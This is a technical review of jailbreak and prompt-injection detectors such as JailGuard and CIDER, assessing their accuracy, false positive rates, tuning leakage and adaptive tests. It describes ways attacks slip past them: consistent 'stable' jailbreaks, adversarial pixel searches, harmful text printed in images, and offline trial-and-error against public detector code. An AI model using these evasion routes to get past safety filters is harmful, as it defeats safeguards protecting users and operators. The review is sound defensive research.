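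The exact formula seems to matter less than comparing answers at all. When Zhang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the mean squared difference between rows of the similarity table, average accuracy on 1,000 text inputs fell only from 80.40% to 78.20%, though the result became more sensitive to the threshold. Two other ways of turning answers into vectors changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

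### Choosing the alterations

Zhang and colleagues built 18 mutators, their name for ways of altering a prompt. Eight alter text and ten alter images. Four of the text mutators replace, insert or delete characters at random, or scatter punctuation through the prompt. A fifth swaps words for synonyms, and a sixth translates the prompt into a random language and back, which tends to remove gibberish and reword role-play templates.

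The last two text mutators are targeted versions of insertion and replacement. Long jailbreaks are often repetitive; one role-play prompt in the paper names its main character 19 times. The targeted mutators count how often each word occurs and score each sentence by adding up the counts of its words. In the three highest-scoring sentences, each character has a 2.5% chance of triggering a change, five times the usual 0.5%. Targeting raised the detection rate of insertion from 70.18% to 79.15%.

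These settings alter long prompts much more than short ones. Ordinary random insertion leaves a 66-character question untouched about 72% of the time, while a 2,000-character role-play prompt gets ten insertions on average. If harmless prompts are mostly short, part of their apparent robustness may come from being altered less.

No single text mutator worked well on every kind of prompt. Inserting punctuation hardly disturbs a long role-play prompt. Translation and synonym replacement do disturb it, but they can also change the meaning of a harmless prompt. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report.

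| Text mutator used alone | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 65.70% | 8.1% |
| Targeted insertion | 79.15% | 11.6% |
| Translation | 83.43% | 20.7% |
| Synonym replacement | 79.30% | 27.5% |

JailGuard therefore mixes alteration methods by default. For each copy of a text prompt, it picks targeted insertion with probability 0.52, and punctuation insertion or translation with probability 0.24 each. An optimisation program chose this mix by testing combinations on answers that Zhang and colleagues had already collected.

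The image mutators flip, rotate or crop a picture, cover part of it with a small black mask, or change its colours or sharpness. The default mix uses blurring with probability 0.45, rotation with 0.34 and posterization, which reduces the number of colour levels, with 0.21. Blurring and posterization can remove small changes an attacker has made to the pixels. Rotation can disrupt an attack that relies on words written in the picture.

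### Results on 11,000 inputs

Zhang and colleagues collected 15 kinds of attack. Twelve were text attacks, seven of them jailbreaks and five prompt injections. The 10,000 text inputs included 4,000 attacks of these 12 kinds. The 1,000 image inputs included 200 attacks with subtle pixel changes, 200 attacks with words written into the picture, and 600 harmless inputs. The text attacks targeted GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, and the image attacks targeted MiniGPT-4, an open multimodal model.

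JailGuard was tested only on attacks that worked. For the text jailbreaks, an automatic grader first had to give the model's answer the highest harmfulness score, and then two of the paper's authors checked it by hand. The detection rate is therefore the share of working attacks that JailGuard catches, which is what a developer would want to know. But the filtering left very few examples of some kinds of attack. Of 300 prompts made with DeepInception, which wraps requests in nested stories, only two remained.

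The idea that jailbreaks are fragile started with GCG suffixes, but GCG isn't one of the twelve text attacks. Most of the jailbreaks in the collection are readable prompts, made from human-written templates or by another language model. JailGuard's results on them are therefore better evidence than SmoothLLM's success against GCG that fragility extends beyond gibberish.

The table compares JailGuard with the most accurate of the other detectors for each kind of input. Accuracy is the share of inputs, both attacks and harmless ones, that a detector classifies correctly. ECSO uses the multimodal model itself to classify whether an input is harmful.

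| Detector | Input | Accuracy | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, default mix | Text | 86.14% | 86.10% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | Text | 74.33% | 44.98% | 6.1% |
| JailGuard, default mix | Images | 82.90% | 88.25% | 20.7% |
| ECSO | Images | 70.70% | 34.00% | 4.8% |

The figures in the last column are again calculated from precision and recall. On text, JailGuard had a recall of 86.10%, so it flagged 3,444 of the 4,000 attacks. Its precision was 80.58%, meaning that attacks made up that share of the prompts it flagged, so it flagged 4,274 prompts in total. The other 830 were harmless, which is 13.8% of the 6,000 harmless prompts.

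JailGuard would therefore block about one harmless text prompt in seven. Zhang and colleagues say they included more harmless prompts than attacks to reflect real use. But if one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 160 flagged prompts would be an attack.

The gap in accuracy also somewhat overstates JailGuard's advantage. A program that flagged nothing would score 60% on this collection. JailGuard caught nearly twice the share of text attacks that SmoothLLM did, but it also flagged more than twice the share of harmless prompts. A fairer comparison would set both detectors to the same false positive rate. In addition, half of the text attacks were prompt injections, which SmoothLLM's search for refusal phrases is not suited to finding.

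Zhang and colleagues tested how much each half of JailGuard's design contributes. When they kept its altered copies but replaced the divergence test with a check for refusal phrases and a majority vote, the detection rate fell from 86.10% to 41.80%. When they kept the divergence test but made the copies with SmoothLLM's scattered replacements, the detection rate was 84.48%, but precision fell to 61.15%, which implies that the detector flagged about 36% of harmless prompts. Comparing the answers therefore catches the extra attacks, but it works acceptably only when the alterations are mild enough not to change the answers to harmless prompts.

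JailGuard needs eight extra answers per prompt. Zhang and colleagues put the price at about one cent for GPT-3.5, with a delay of one or two seconds if the model answers all the copies at once. Running eight copies together increased MiniGPT-4's memory use by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues suggest four to six copies where resources are limited. Wang and colleagues classify JailGuard as a detector that runs after the model, and expect methods that require several answers to add noticeable delay.

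Using a smaller model to answer the copies would take less compute, but the JailGuard paper warns that a much weaker model could give erratic answers to harmless prompts too. In a test on 100 attacks, using a stronger model, GPT-4o, improved detection rates by 2% to 13%, depending on the mutator. The test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether false positives would also change.

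### Did the test include the tuning data?

JailGuard's main published accuracies almost certainly include data used to tune it. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the default mixes using 70% of their collection. The remaining 30% would normally serve as the test set, because a detector tends to do better on data used to tune it, but the paper says that the main results cover the "whole" text and image datasets. The published accuracies match the full datasets, at 829 correct verdicts out of 1,000 for images (82.90%) and 8,614 out of 10,000 for text (86.14%). Neither figure is possible on the 30% alone. Out of 300 image inputs, 248 correct verdicts would give 82.67% and 249 would give 83.00%. Out of 3,000 text inputs, 2,584 would give 86.13% and 2,585 would give 86.17%.

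For text, this probably inflates the result by a few percentage points at most. Zhang and colleagues tuned only a threshold and a handful of probabilities, on 7,000 inputs. When they picked at random from all the text mutators instead of using the tuned mix, accuracy was still 82.31%. The exact threshold doesn't matter much either, since most mutators kept an accuracy of around 80% at any value from 0.01 to 0.1. The image result is less certain. The tuned mix beat the best single image mutator by only 1.8 percentage points, and with 700 inputs to tune on, a gain that small could come from the tuning alone.

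Testing on the other 30% would have fixed this problem, but those inputs contain the same 15 kinds of attack, which is a larger problem. Zhang and colleagues also designed the targeted mutators after studying attacks that had got past the random ones. The published accuracy is therefore an estimate for attacks like those in the collection, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that JailGuard may do worse on new attack methods.

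## Where JailGuard's fragility premise breaks

Zhang and colleagues ran one adaptive test on JailGuard, targeting the step that finds a prompt's most repetitive sentences and alters them more heavily. They assumed an attacker who knows exactly how this step works and adds repetitive but harmless text, so that the heaviest alterations fall on the padding. They padded 200 attacks this way and tried four text mutators, one at a time, on the original and padded versions.

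| Mutator used alone | Original attacks flagged | Padded attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The largest fall is six points, or 12 of the 200 prompts. The two random mutators also missed three or four more prompts than before, although they don't count words, which is what the padding exploits. Changes that small could easily be chance, since the alterations are random. Zhang and colleagues had argued that misdirecting the targeting would at worst make a targeted mutator random. The results fit this argument, because each targeted mutator still caught more attacks on padded prompts than its random counterpart did.

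The JailGuard paper concludes that its detector can withstand adaptive attacks, but its test was much too narrow to show that. The test padded the attacks, which changes where the heavy alterations land but leaves the attack about as fragile as before. JailGuard detects an attack when the answers to its altered copies differ, so an attack whose copies all get similar, harmful answers could evade it. The test didn't look for such attacks, and it left out the default mix of mutators and all image attacks.

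The paper also argues that an attacker can't know which characters JailGuard will change. This is true, but the kinds of alteration are public, so an attacker can look for attacks that survive most of them. Carlini and Wagner beat the dropout detector for images on the same principle. The search would be harder with text, and testing each candidate would take several answers from the model instead of one. A padding test can't measure how much protection that extra work gives.

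The three independent tests described below used existing attacks that weren't adapted to JailGuard. They can show that the premise fails for some attacks and models, but not how often an attacker who set out to beat JailGuard would succeed.

### Stable attacks and unstable harmless prompts

Some attacks survive alteration even though nobody designed them to. Zhang and colleagues found examples among the inputs that JailGuard misjudged. It would have judged most of these inputs correctly using at least one of the three mutators in its default mix alone. It would have misjudged the other 411 text inputs and 18 image inputs whichever of the three it used. Those 411 make up about 30% of the text errors. If only the inputs that all three mutators missed counted as errors, accuracy would have been 95.89% on text and 98.20% on images.

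The other 70% depend partly on luck. JailGuard draws new alterations every time, so it may flag an attack on one attempt and pass it on the next. A prompt with a 14% chance of passing each time would have a 53% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The attacks that defeated all three mutators mostly asked about less serious harms. One asked for help with a story in which a character takes valuables across a border without attracting attention. GPT-3.5 tends to treat such a request as harmless, so it answers every altered copy and the divergence stays low. These requests may need little disguise to get an answer, whereas JailGuard assumes that an attack depends on a fragile one.

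The harmless prompts in this group had the opposite problem: their answers diverged enough for JailGuard to flag them. Asked to suggest names for a Telegram group, a model gives different names each time, even when the question stays the same. JailGuard can also flag a factual question if the model words one answer oddly. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of copies of a question about whether Antarctica is at the north or south pole, a few correct but strangely worded answers raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold. A harmless request that sounds dangerous also looks just like a fragile jailbreak if the model answers some copies and refuses others.

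*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) gives three more examples, from tests on models that accept images:

- **A stable attack.** The model complied with every reworded version of a request for ways to judge personality from a person's face. All the answers discussed the same subject, so the divergence was low.
- **A harmful answer that starts as a refusal.** Some copies got a plain refusal. Others got the same refusal followed by harmful text. The shared opening made the answers look alike to JailGuard.
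- **An ambiguous picture.** A user asked the model to read a blurry CAPTCHA, a picture of distorted letters, and it read different letters each time. The answers were only a sentence long, so the changed letters made up much of each one, and the divergence was high.

The second example works because JailGuard represents an answer by the average of its word vectors. Suppose half of an answer is a refusal and half is harmful text, and the two halves have vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.3. The whole answer then has a similarity of about 0.81 to a plain refusal. No split of the eight copies between plain refusals and mixed answers gives a divergence above about 0.023, which is just below JailGuard's threshold of 0.025 for images.

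JailGuard as Zhang and colleagues designed it should usually catch this attack, because it flags any input for which every answer contains a refusal phrase, and the mixed answers still contain an apology. The re-test's description of its own version of JailGuard doesn't include this rule. The stable attack damages the premise more, because its answers contain no refusals to trigger the rule.

### Results on other models

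The same paper tested JailGuard on a balanced mixture of attacks and harmless inputs, some with images and some with text alone. With the model LLaVA, JailGuard flagged 86.0% of the attacks, almost the same as in its developers' text test, but also 35.3% of the harmless inputs, and its AUROC was 0.778. With Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged 64.1% of the attacks and 51.9% of the harmless inputs, and its AUROC was 0.440, worse than guessing.

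Part of the problem was the rotation mutator. Many harmless inputs came from VizWiz, a collection of questions about photographs taken by blind people, and rotating a photograph could change the model's answer. Qwen2.5-VL also refused some attacks nearly every time, so their divergence was low and they looked harmless. JailGuard's rule about refusals is meant to prevent this. The paper acknowledges that its set-up may be suboptimal and may understate JailGuard's performance. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning JailGuard for each model, but this test kept their default thresholds and mix of mutators. New thresholds could have changed the detection and false positive rates, but not the AUROC.

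*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found similarly weak results with a version of MiniGPT-4, the model Zhang and colleagues had used for images. It tested how well JailGuard could tell attacks from three benchmarks apart from harmless questions in MM-Vet, which tests skills such as reading text in pictures, spatial awareness and mathematics. JailGuard's AUROC was 0.47 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.52 on FigStep, 0.80 on JailBreakV-28K and 0.48 on all the attacks combined.

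The difference between the benchmarks may come from how the attacks work. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep put harmful words into pictures. If the model can still read the words after some blurring, it will probably treat every copy the same way. JailBreakV-28K draws on text jailbreaks written for language models, and the long templates in these jailbreaks are easier to disrupt. The harmless questions could also have raised the false positive rate, because blurring or rotating a picture can easily change the answer to a question about small print or the position of an object.

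The MM-SafetyBench result is harder to reconcile with the original one. Zhang and colleagues took 200 of their image attacks from that benchmark, and JailGuard flagged 88.25% of their image attacks overall. But they kept only attacks that had worked on MiniGPT-4, and they tuned JailGuard on 70% of their collection. Without that filtering, the benchmark would include attacks that the model always refuses or misunderstands. These attacks produce low divergence, so they lower an AUROC calculated from divergence alone, even if JailGuard's rule about refusals would have flagged them.

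In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested JailGuard on five models. They paired each of 160 harmful requests with each of five pictures whose pixels had been altered by an attack, for a total of 800 pairs. They also measured how long each model took to process one pair and write an answer of up to 300 tokens.

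| Protected model | Attacks flagged by JailGuard | Time without JailGuard | Time with JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32.25% | 5.46 s | 47.83 s |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 39.50% | 6.39 s | 53.21 s |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% | 37.00 s | 313.78 s |
| Qwen-VL | 77.50% | 6.02 s | 48.48 s |
| GPT-4V | 94.00% | 7.55 s | 61.04 s |

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences in detection to the models' safety training. JailGuard can only detect an attack when the model's responses to variants of the same input differ, and a model that rarely refuses produces few such differences. This explanation fits LLaVA, on which 60% of the attacks worked without a defence. It fits InstructBLIP less well, because that model had the lowest detection rate even though few of the attacks worked on it. Perhaps InstructBLIP often gave similar answers that neither refused nor helped, which JailGuard would have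 let through.

The high detection rates are also less impressive than they look. JailGuard flagged 94% of the attacks on GPT-4V, but slightly more attacks succeeded with JailGuard than without it. The same happened with Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. A filter that only adds refusals can't make an attack work, so the rise is probably random variation between runs. But if JailGuard had stopped most of the attacks that worked, the success rate should have fallen. Few attacks worked on these three models even without JailGuard, so most of those it flagged would have failed anyway. Xu and colleagues give no false positive rate for JailGuard, so it may also have flagged many harmless inputs to reach 94%.

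JailGuard increased the running time by a factor of 8.05 to 8.76, about what one would expect if the model answers eight copies one after another. Zhang and colleagues estimated a much shorter delay, assuming that the model answers all the copies at once.

All three independent tests come from papers that propose a rival detector, so the researchers had little reason to optimise JailGuard's performance. But the strong dependence on the protected model is plausible, because JailGuard's only measure of harm is that model's behaviour. A developer would have to retest JailGuard on each new model, including on attacks that the model answers consistently.

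### Another detector built on fragility

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) defend the premise in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. They point out that automated attacks usually need many rounds of refinement to find a prompt that works. They infer that working jailbreaks occupy small, isolated regions surrounded by prompts the model would refuse, so a small change in the right direction should make the model refuse again.

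The inference isn't conclusive, because a long search can lead to a large group of working prompts as well as to a single one. If an attacker finds a template that works for many requests and in many wordings, changing a few words may not break it. The argument therefore needs experimental support.

Lin and colleagues add noise to the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) instead of to the text. In an exploratory experiment, they added noise to a single number in a token's embedding and tried strengths from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05. They report that for each jailbreak, whichever attack had produced it, at least one strength made the model refuse, and that no strength made it refuse a harmless prompt. Very strong noise made the model write gibberish. Strengths that caused a refusal were scattered among others that had no effect, so increasing the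 noise was not a reliable way to find one.

Trying every strength took about an hour per prompt on one graphics card, so the detector uses a shorter search:

1. It moves a token's embedding step by step towards one of a few "anchor" tokens, which the researchers had found near many of the disturbances that caused refusals. At each step it checks whether the model refuses.
2. If none of the anchors works, it tries random noise strengths, and narrows the range whenever the model produces gibberish.
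3. It flags the prompt if it finds a refusal before it reaches a fixed limit on the number of attempts. Otherwise it lets the prompt through.

This avoids JailGuard's trouble with open-ended questions, because eight different lists of group names don't matter if none of them is a refusal. On two collections of ordinary instructions, AlpacaEval and IFEval, the false positive rate was at most 2% for each of three open models. Neither collection concentrates on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the most likely to trigger refusals when disturbed. The search also takes longest on harmless prompts, because it must use all its attempts before letting them through. The detection rate reached about 90% after 50 attempts, whereas JailGuard uses eight copies.

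The detector caught between 87% and 100% of the attacks made with four methods, including GCG and PAIR. It caught only 65% of prompts on Vicuna, 68% on Llama-2 and 52% on Qwen2.5 when they came from AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that develops its own jailbreak strategies. Either a suitable disturbance exists for every jailbreak, as the exploratory experiment suggested, and the shorter search often failed to find it, or some of these prompts aren't fragile in the way the premise requires.

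The paper is also only indirect evidence about JailGuard, which it didn't test. Lin and colleagues found that disturbing embeddings restored refusals more effectively than changing the text. SmoothLLM's character changes reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success on Qwen2.5 only from 60% to 53%. For models whose internals the defender can't access, they built a version that finds disturbances on an open model and turns them into replacement words. It caught 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini-2.5 when it tried many replacements per prompt, but only 18% and 22% with a single replacement. They don't report a false positive rate for many replacements, although each extra one is another chance for a harmless prompt to be refused.

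In their adaptive test, the attacker knows about the detector and runs PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo against the model with the detector in place. PAIR succeeded at most 4% of the time. The table shows the success rates for AutoDAN-Turbo.

| Protected model | No defence | Detector, ordinary attack | Detector, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 75% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 10% | 17% |
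| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 29% | 30% |

This is a better test than padding 200 prompts, because the attack can respond to the whole defence, not just one step. The detector prevented many attacks, but about half of those that worked on undefended Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 still worked. The attacker was fairly weak. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo learn from a model's replies without using its internals. Lin and colleagues describe no change to either method beyond running it against the defended model. They didn't test a white-box attacker who searches directly for prompts that keep working when the embeddings are disturbed.

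## CIDER: checking whether an image carries the harmful request

Unlike JailGuard, CIDER (Cross-modality Information Detector) works without any answers from the protected model. Xu and colleagues introduced it in the 2024 paper where they also tested JailGuard. They built it for one kind of attack, in which a computer search adjusts the pixels of a picture until a multimodal model answers the harmful request sent with the picture. CIDER measures how close the picture is in meaning to the request, removes noise from the picture, and measures again. If the similarity drops by more than a set amount, CIDER refuses the request.

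### How a picture can jailbreak a model

In a typical multimodal model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's text, so changing the pixels can change its answer.

The attacker chooses a harmful request *q* and an answer *a* that the model would normally refuse to give, then looks for the picture *x* that makes this answer most likely:

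$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{x}\ \log p(a\mid q,x)$$

This is almost the same search that fools an image classifier, except that the goal is a piece of text instead of a wrong label. The request can stay in plain words, and the picture makes the model answer a request it would refuse if the text were sent alone.

The search needs white-box access to a multimodal model, but not necessarily the one under attack. Xu and colleagues used pictures from an earlier study of such attacks, and the same pictures worked more than half the time on both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

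### What the altered pictures have in common

CIDER assumes that the search copies harmful content from the request into the picture. An altered picture should then be closer in meaning to a harmful request than an ordinary picture is.

To test this, Xu and colleagues took 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and paired each one with five altered pictures and five ordinary photographs. They used LLaVA's encoders to embed every request and picture, then computed the cosine similarity of each pair. The altered pictures were almost always closer to a given request than the photographs were.

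This difference isn't enough for a detector, because some requests are closer than others to every picture. In an invented example, one request has a similarity of 0.15 to a photograph and 0.19 to an altered picture, while another has 0.20 and 0.24. The altered picture is closer both times, but any cut-off low enough to flag it for the first request, at 0.19, also flags the photograph for the second, at 0.20.

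Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each picture with a cleaned version of itself. They cleaned the pictures with a diffusion model, which removes noise from an image in many small steps. Over 350 steps, the altered pictures' similarity to the harmful requests fell steadily, while the photographs' similarity changed less. The size of the drop separated the two groups much better than the original similarity did.

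These results are better evidence that CIDER works than of why it works. Each altered picture was paired with all 40 requests, so it can't have held the particular content of each. It might have held something common to harmful requests in general, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare the altered pictures with harmless requests. The search may therefore have moved the pictures closer to text of many kinds. In that case CIDER would still work on these attacks, but by detecting removable noise rather than harmful meaning.

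*FeatureLens* (2025) suggests that a detector may not need the text. It describes a detector based on features of the picture and tests it on equal numbers of clean images and images altered by the same kind of attack. Accuracy was 86.82% when the attack could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 98.20% when there was no limit. These figures don't directly measure CIDER's accuracy, but they show that a single detection rate for altered pictures can hide large differences between faint and heavy alterations.

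### From denoising to a verdict

For each pair of text and picture, CIDER does the following:

1. It computes the similarity $s_0$ between the text and the original picture.
2. It denoises the picture for up to 350 steps. After every 50 steps it computes the similarity $s_k$ between the text and the partly cleaned picture, where *k* is the number of steps so far.
3. It flags the input if, at any of these seven checks,

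$$s_0-s_k>\tau$$

4. If it flags the input, it returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it sends the text and the original picture, not the cleaned one, to the protected model.

To set the threshold τ, Xu and colleagues paired harmful requests with ordinary photographs and measured the drops in similarity. They compared thresholds at which 80% to 100% of these clean pairs passed and chose the one at 95%, which they judged a good balance between catching altered pictures and passing clean ones.

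In an invented example, a developer has 20 clean pairs. The largest drop is below 0.010 in 19 of them and 0.016 in the other, so setting τ at 0.010 lets 95% pass. An altered picture's similarity to the request is 0.210 at first, 0.204 after 50 steps, 0.201 after 100 and 0.196 after 150. The drops from the first value are 0.006, 0.009 and 0.014, so CIDER flags the picture at the third check. A photograph whose similarity falls from 0.170 to no lower than 0.166 passes, because its largest drop is 0.004.

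CIDER only checks whether somebody has tampered with the picture, so an untampered photograph should pass even if the request that comes with it is harmful. The protected model then has to refuse the request. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the 5% false positive rate applies to harmful requests sent with ordinary photographs, a combination that few harmless users send.

### How many attacks it caught

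Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on three sets of attacks. The first combined HarmBench requests with the altered pictures described above. The second used the same kind of picture with 200 requests from RedTeam-2K, a larger collection. The third used new pictures made with ImgJP, another attack that searches for pixel values. The table shows the attack success rate without and with CIDER, with the detection rate in the last row.

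| Protected model | HarmBench | RedTeam-2K | ImgJP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 29.87% → 1.87% | 61.0% → 3.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57% → 9% | 43.75% → 15.63% | 52.5% → 4.0% |
| InstructBLIP | low → 2% | 24.13% → 4.37% | 4.0% → 1.5% |
| Qwen-VL | low → 1% | 10.62% → 2.37% | 6.5% → 0.0% |
| **Attacks flagged** | 79.69% | 81.37% | 93.87% |

CIDER's detection rate is the same whichever model it protects, whereas JailGuard's varied widely. CIDER was also much faster. It added 1.02 seconds per input on average, or 3% to 19% of the time the models took without it, and the delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

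The ImgJP result is the best evidence that CIDER generalises. The pictures came from an attack that Xu and colleagues hadn't used when they chose the pass rate, and CIDER caught more of them than of the original ones. They suggest that attacks of this type leave similar noise in the picture whatever the target model, so one threshold works for all of them. But both attacks adjust pixels to make a chosen answer more likely, so this result only tests CIDER on an attack similar to the original.

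The protection a detection rate provides depends on which attacks get through. On RedTeam-2K, CIDER prevented 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on LLaVA, but only 64% of those on MiniGPT-4. It missed 149 of the 800 pairs, and 125 of those (about 84%) got a harmful answer from MiniGPT-4, compared with 44% of all pairs without a detector. On HarmBench, CIDER missed a fifth of the pairs, but none of those got a harmful answer from LLaVA. CIDER uses LLaVA's encoders, so it may be better at detecting the alterations that affect LLaVA. However, the ImgJP results don't show the same advantage, and Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

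The HarmBench detection rate also seems to come from fewer attacks than the paper states. Xu and colleagues describe 800 pairs, but 79.69% of 800 isn't a whole number. It does match 510 out of 640. The attack success rates that the paper gives for MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL with CIDER (9.22%, 2.34% and 1.09%) also fit a total of 640. Most likely, this test paired the 160 requests with four pictures instead of five. JailGuard's detection rates fit 800 pairs but not 640, so the two detectors probably weren't tested on exactly the same attacks.

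A missing picture matters more than 160 missing pairs normally would, because pairs that share a picture aren't independent. If one of four pictures has alterations too faint for CIDER to detect, CIDER could miss it with nearly every request, and the detection rate would be close to 75% even if it caught the other three every time. Xu and colleagues don't break the rate down by picture. The test covers many requests, but it gives little evidence of how CIDER would do on a wide range of altered pictures.

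### The loss on ordinary questions

Xu and colleagues tested how CIDER affects ordinary use by running the protected models on MM-Vet, the benchmark of harmless questions about pictures that Nian and colleagues later used to test JailGuard. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 1. CIDER lowered the models' overall scores by about 30%. The loss was largest for recognition, knowledge and language generation, and small for reading text, spatial awareness and mathematics.

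The 30% loss looks inconsistent with a false positive rate of 5%. CIDER passes unflagged images on unchanged, so it can lower a score only by refusing. It must therefore have refused questions worth about 30% of the marks the models would otherwise have earned.

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to CIDER's strictness, since it rejects any request whose image it flags. They also tried a milder version that sends the cleaned image to the model instead of refusing. This version hardly affected the scores, but it gave much weaker protection. They suggest that future work could use several thresholds, so that the system treats some kinds of content less strictly.

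CIDER may have raised so many false alarms because its threshold was set on the wrong kind of harmless input. Xu and colleagues set it using photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests. The similarity between text and photograph was probably low to begin with, so denoising could not reduce it much. In MM-Vet, the question is about the picture, so the two should start out more similar. If denoising wipes out the details that the question mentions, the similarity will fall, as it does for an altered picture.

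Suppose a user sends a photograph of a dog and asks about its breed. The denoiser smooths the dog's coat, which lowers the similarity from 0.280 to 0.262. This drop of 0.018 exceeds the 0.010 threshold from the invented example above, so CIDER refuses to answer, even though nobody has tampered with the photograph.

The pattern across skills fits this explanation reasonably well, because a question about recognising something often names or describes what is in the picture, while a question about a photographed equation may not. A comparison of denoisers also fits. When Xu and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with non-local means, a traditional filter that averages similar patches of an image, the average MM-Vet score across four models fell from 18.5 to 17.2 out of 100. They say the diffusion model preserves important details better. CIDER never shows the cleaned picture to the protected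 model, so those details can only affect the score by changing the number of false alarms.

Two other features of the calibration may have contributed. The clean pairs seem to have included only five photographs, whereas the pictures in MM-Vet are much more varied. The formula for the pass rate also includes only one denoised version of each picture, while the finished detector flags a picture if it fails any of seven checks. If Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only one check, the whole detector's false positive rate would be above 5% even on the calibration pairs.

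A developer could test the main explanation by setting the threshold on harmless questions paired with the pictures they are about. The threshold would probably have to be higher, and CIDER would then catch fewer attacks. The published results don't show how many fewer, so they don't establish that one threshold can give both a 79.69% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate on ordinary use.

If one request in 1,000 were an attack of this kind and CIDER caught 79.69% of them, about one flag in 64 would be correct at a 5% false positive rate, compared with about one in 380 at a 30% rate.

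### Harmful text drawn as a picture

An attacker can write a harmful request in a picture instead of adjusting its pixels to carry the request. A filter that reads only text can't detect a request that appears only in a picture. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that disguise a request in this and other ways. It tested six kinds of picture containing text, including numbered lists, flowcharts and faint print, each accompanied by harmlessly worded text.

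They built their own version of CIDER and tested it on these pictures. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs drawn in the same way, it caught 1.0% of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. It caught half of the attacks only when it also blocked half of the harmless inputs.

The code that produced these numbers was wrong, so they are not reliable evidence about CIDER. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later found that their code compared texts and images in the wrong embedding space, where the similarities don't measure what CIDER needs. They corrected the code but didn't rerun the test. In their supplement, they write that a faithful version might do better and that they don't offer the result as evidence about the published method. Later in the supplement, however, they repeat the AUROC without this warning and call CIDER "dominated, not merely weak", which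 is a stronger claim than the test can support.

The version of CIDER that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested also used a different denoiser, a neural network called DnCNN that cleans the picture in a single pass. Xu and colleagues' code includes DnCNN as an option, but their main results came from the diffusion model with its seven checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues said they used DnCNN because the released code didn't include the diffusion model's trained weights. They added the diffusion model when they corrected the code, again without repeating the test.

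Even so, a correct version might well fail on these pictures. CIDER looks for a drop in similarity when noise is removed, and clearly printed words aren't noise. The text sent with the picture is also harmless in these attacks, so CIDER would compare the picture with the wrong text. Xu and colleagues didn't design CIDER for such attacks. They write that text-recognition software can deal with them, and list CIDER's effect on other kinds of jailbreak as uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the failure as a mismatch between the detector and the attacks, not as a defect in CIDER.

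The mismatch still matters to anyone deciding what to install, because an attacker can choose the type of picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried eleven disguises for each harmful request, five of them using only text, and counted the request as answered if any disguise worked. By this measure, attackers got answers to 89% of the requests with no defence, and the figure was the same with the team's version of CIDER at every threshold. CIDER blocked up to 9% of the individual attacks, but for each request it affected, some other disguise still worked. The coding error makes the exact figures doubtful, but even a perfect detector of altered pixels could fail in this way if the attacker can switch to printed words.

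### An attacker who knows about the denoiser

Xu and colleagues' paper contains only static tests of CIDER. *HiddenDetect* (2025), which presents a rival detector, includes CIDER in a comparison on a fixed collection of attacks, which is also a static test. A brief search found no adaptive test of CIDER by anyone else.

Such a test would have to examine the assumption that any picture that makes a model answer a harmful request becomes less similar to that request when denoised. The attack's goal doesn't require this drop in similarity. The attacker searches for a picture that makes the harmful answer more likely, and the drop is a side effect that Xu and colleagues observed in pictures from two attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that several supposed marks of adversarial images were side effects of this kind, and that attackers could avoid them.

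Xu and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt the assumption. Denoising reduced the altered pictures' similarity to the harmful requests, but the pictures still jailbroke the model for a significant number of those requests. This is presumably also why the milder version of CIDER, which passes on the cleaned picture, protected the models so poorly. The attack therefore also works through parts of the alteration that CIDER does not measure. It is unknown whether a search could find pictures that jailbreak a model through those parts alone.

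The denoiser might slow that search, because a white-box attacker would have to trace each pixel's effect on CIDER's score through hundreds of denoising steps. But an attacker could also use trial and error, and 10,000 runs of the detector at 1.02 seconds each would take less than three hours. CIDER's code and LLaVA's encoders are public, so the attacker could run these trials on their own computer without sending any suspicious requests to the target system.

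CIDER does not depend on the model it protects, which is convenient but could also help an attacker. Xu and colleagues propose using the same detector and threshold in front of many different models. An image that passed CIDER with a given request would therefore pass in front of all of them, though it would still have to work on each model.

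## JBShield: a detector that reads the model's internal state, broken and rebuilt

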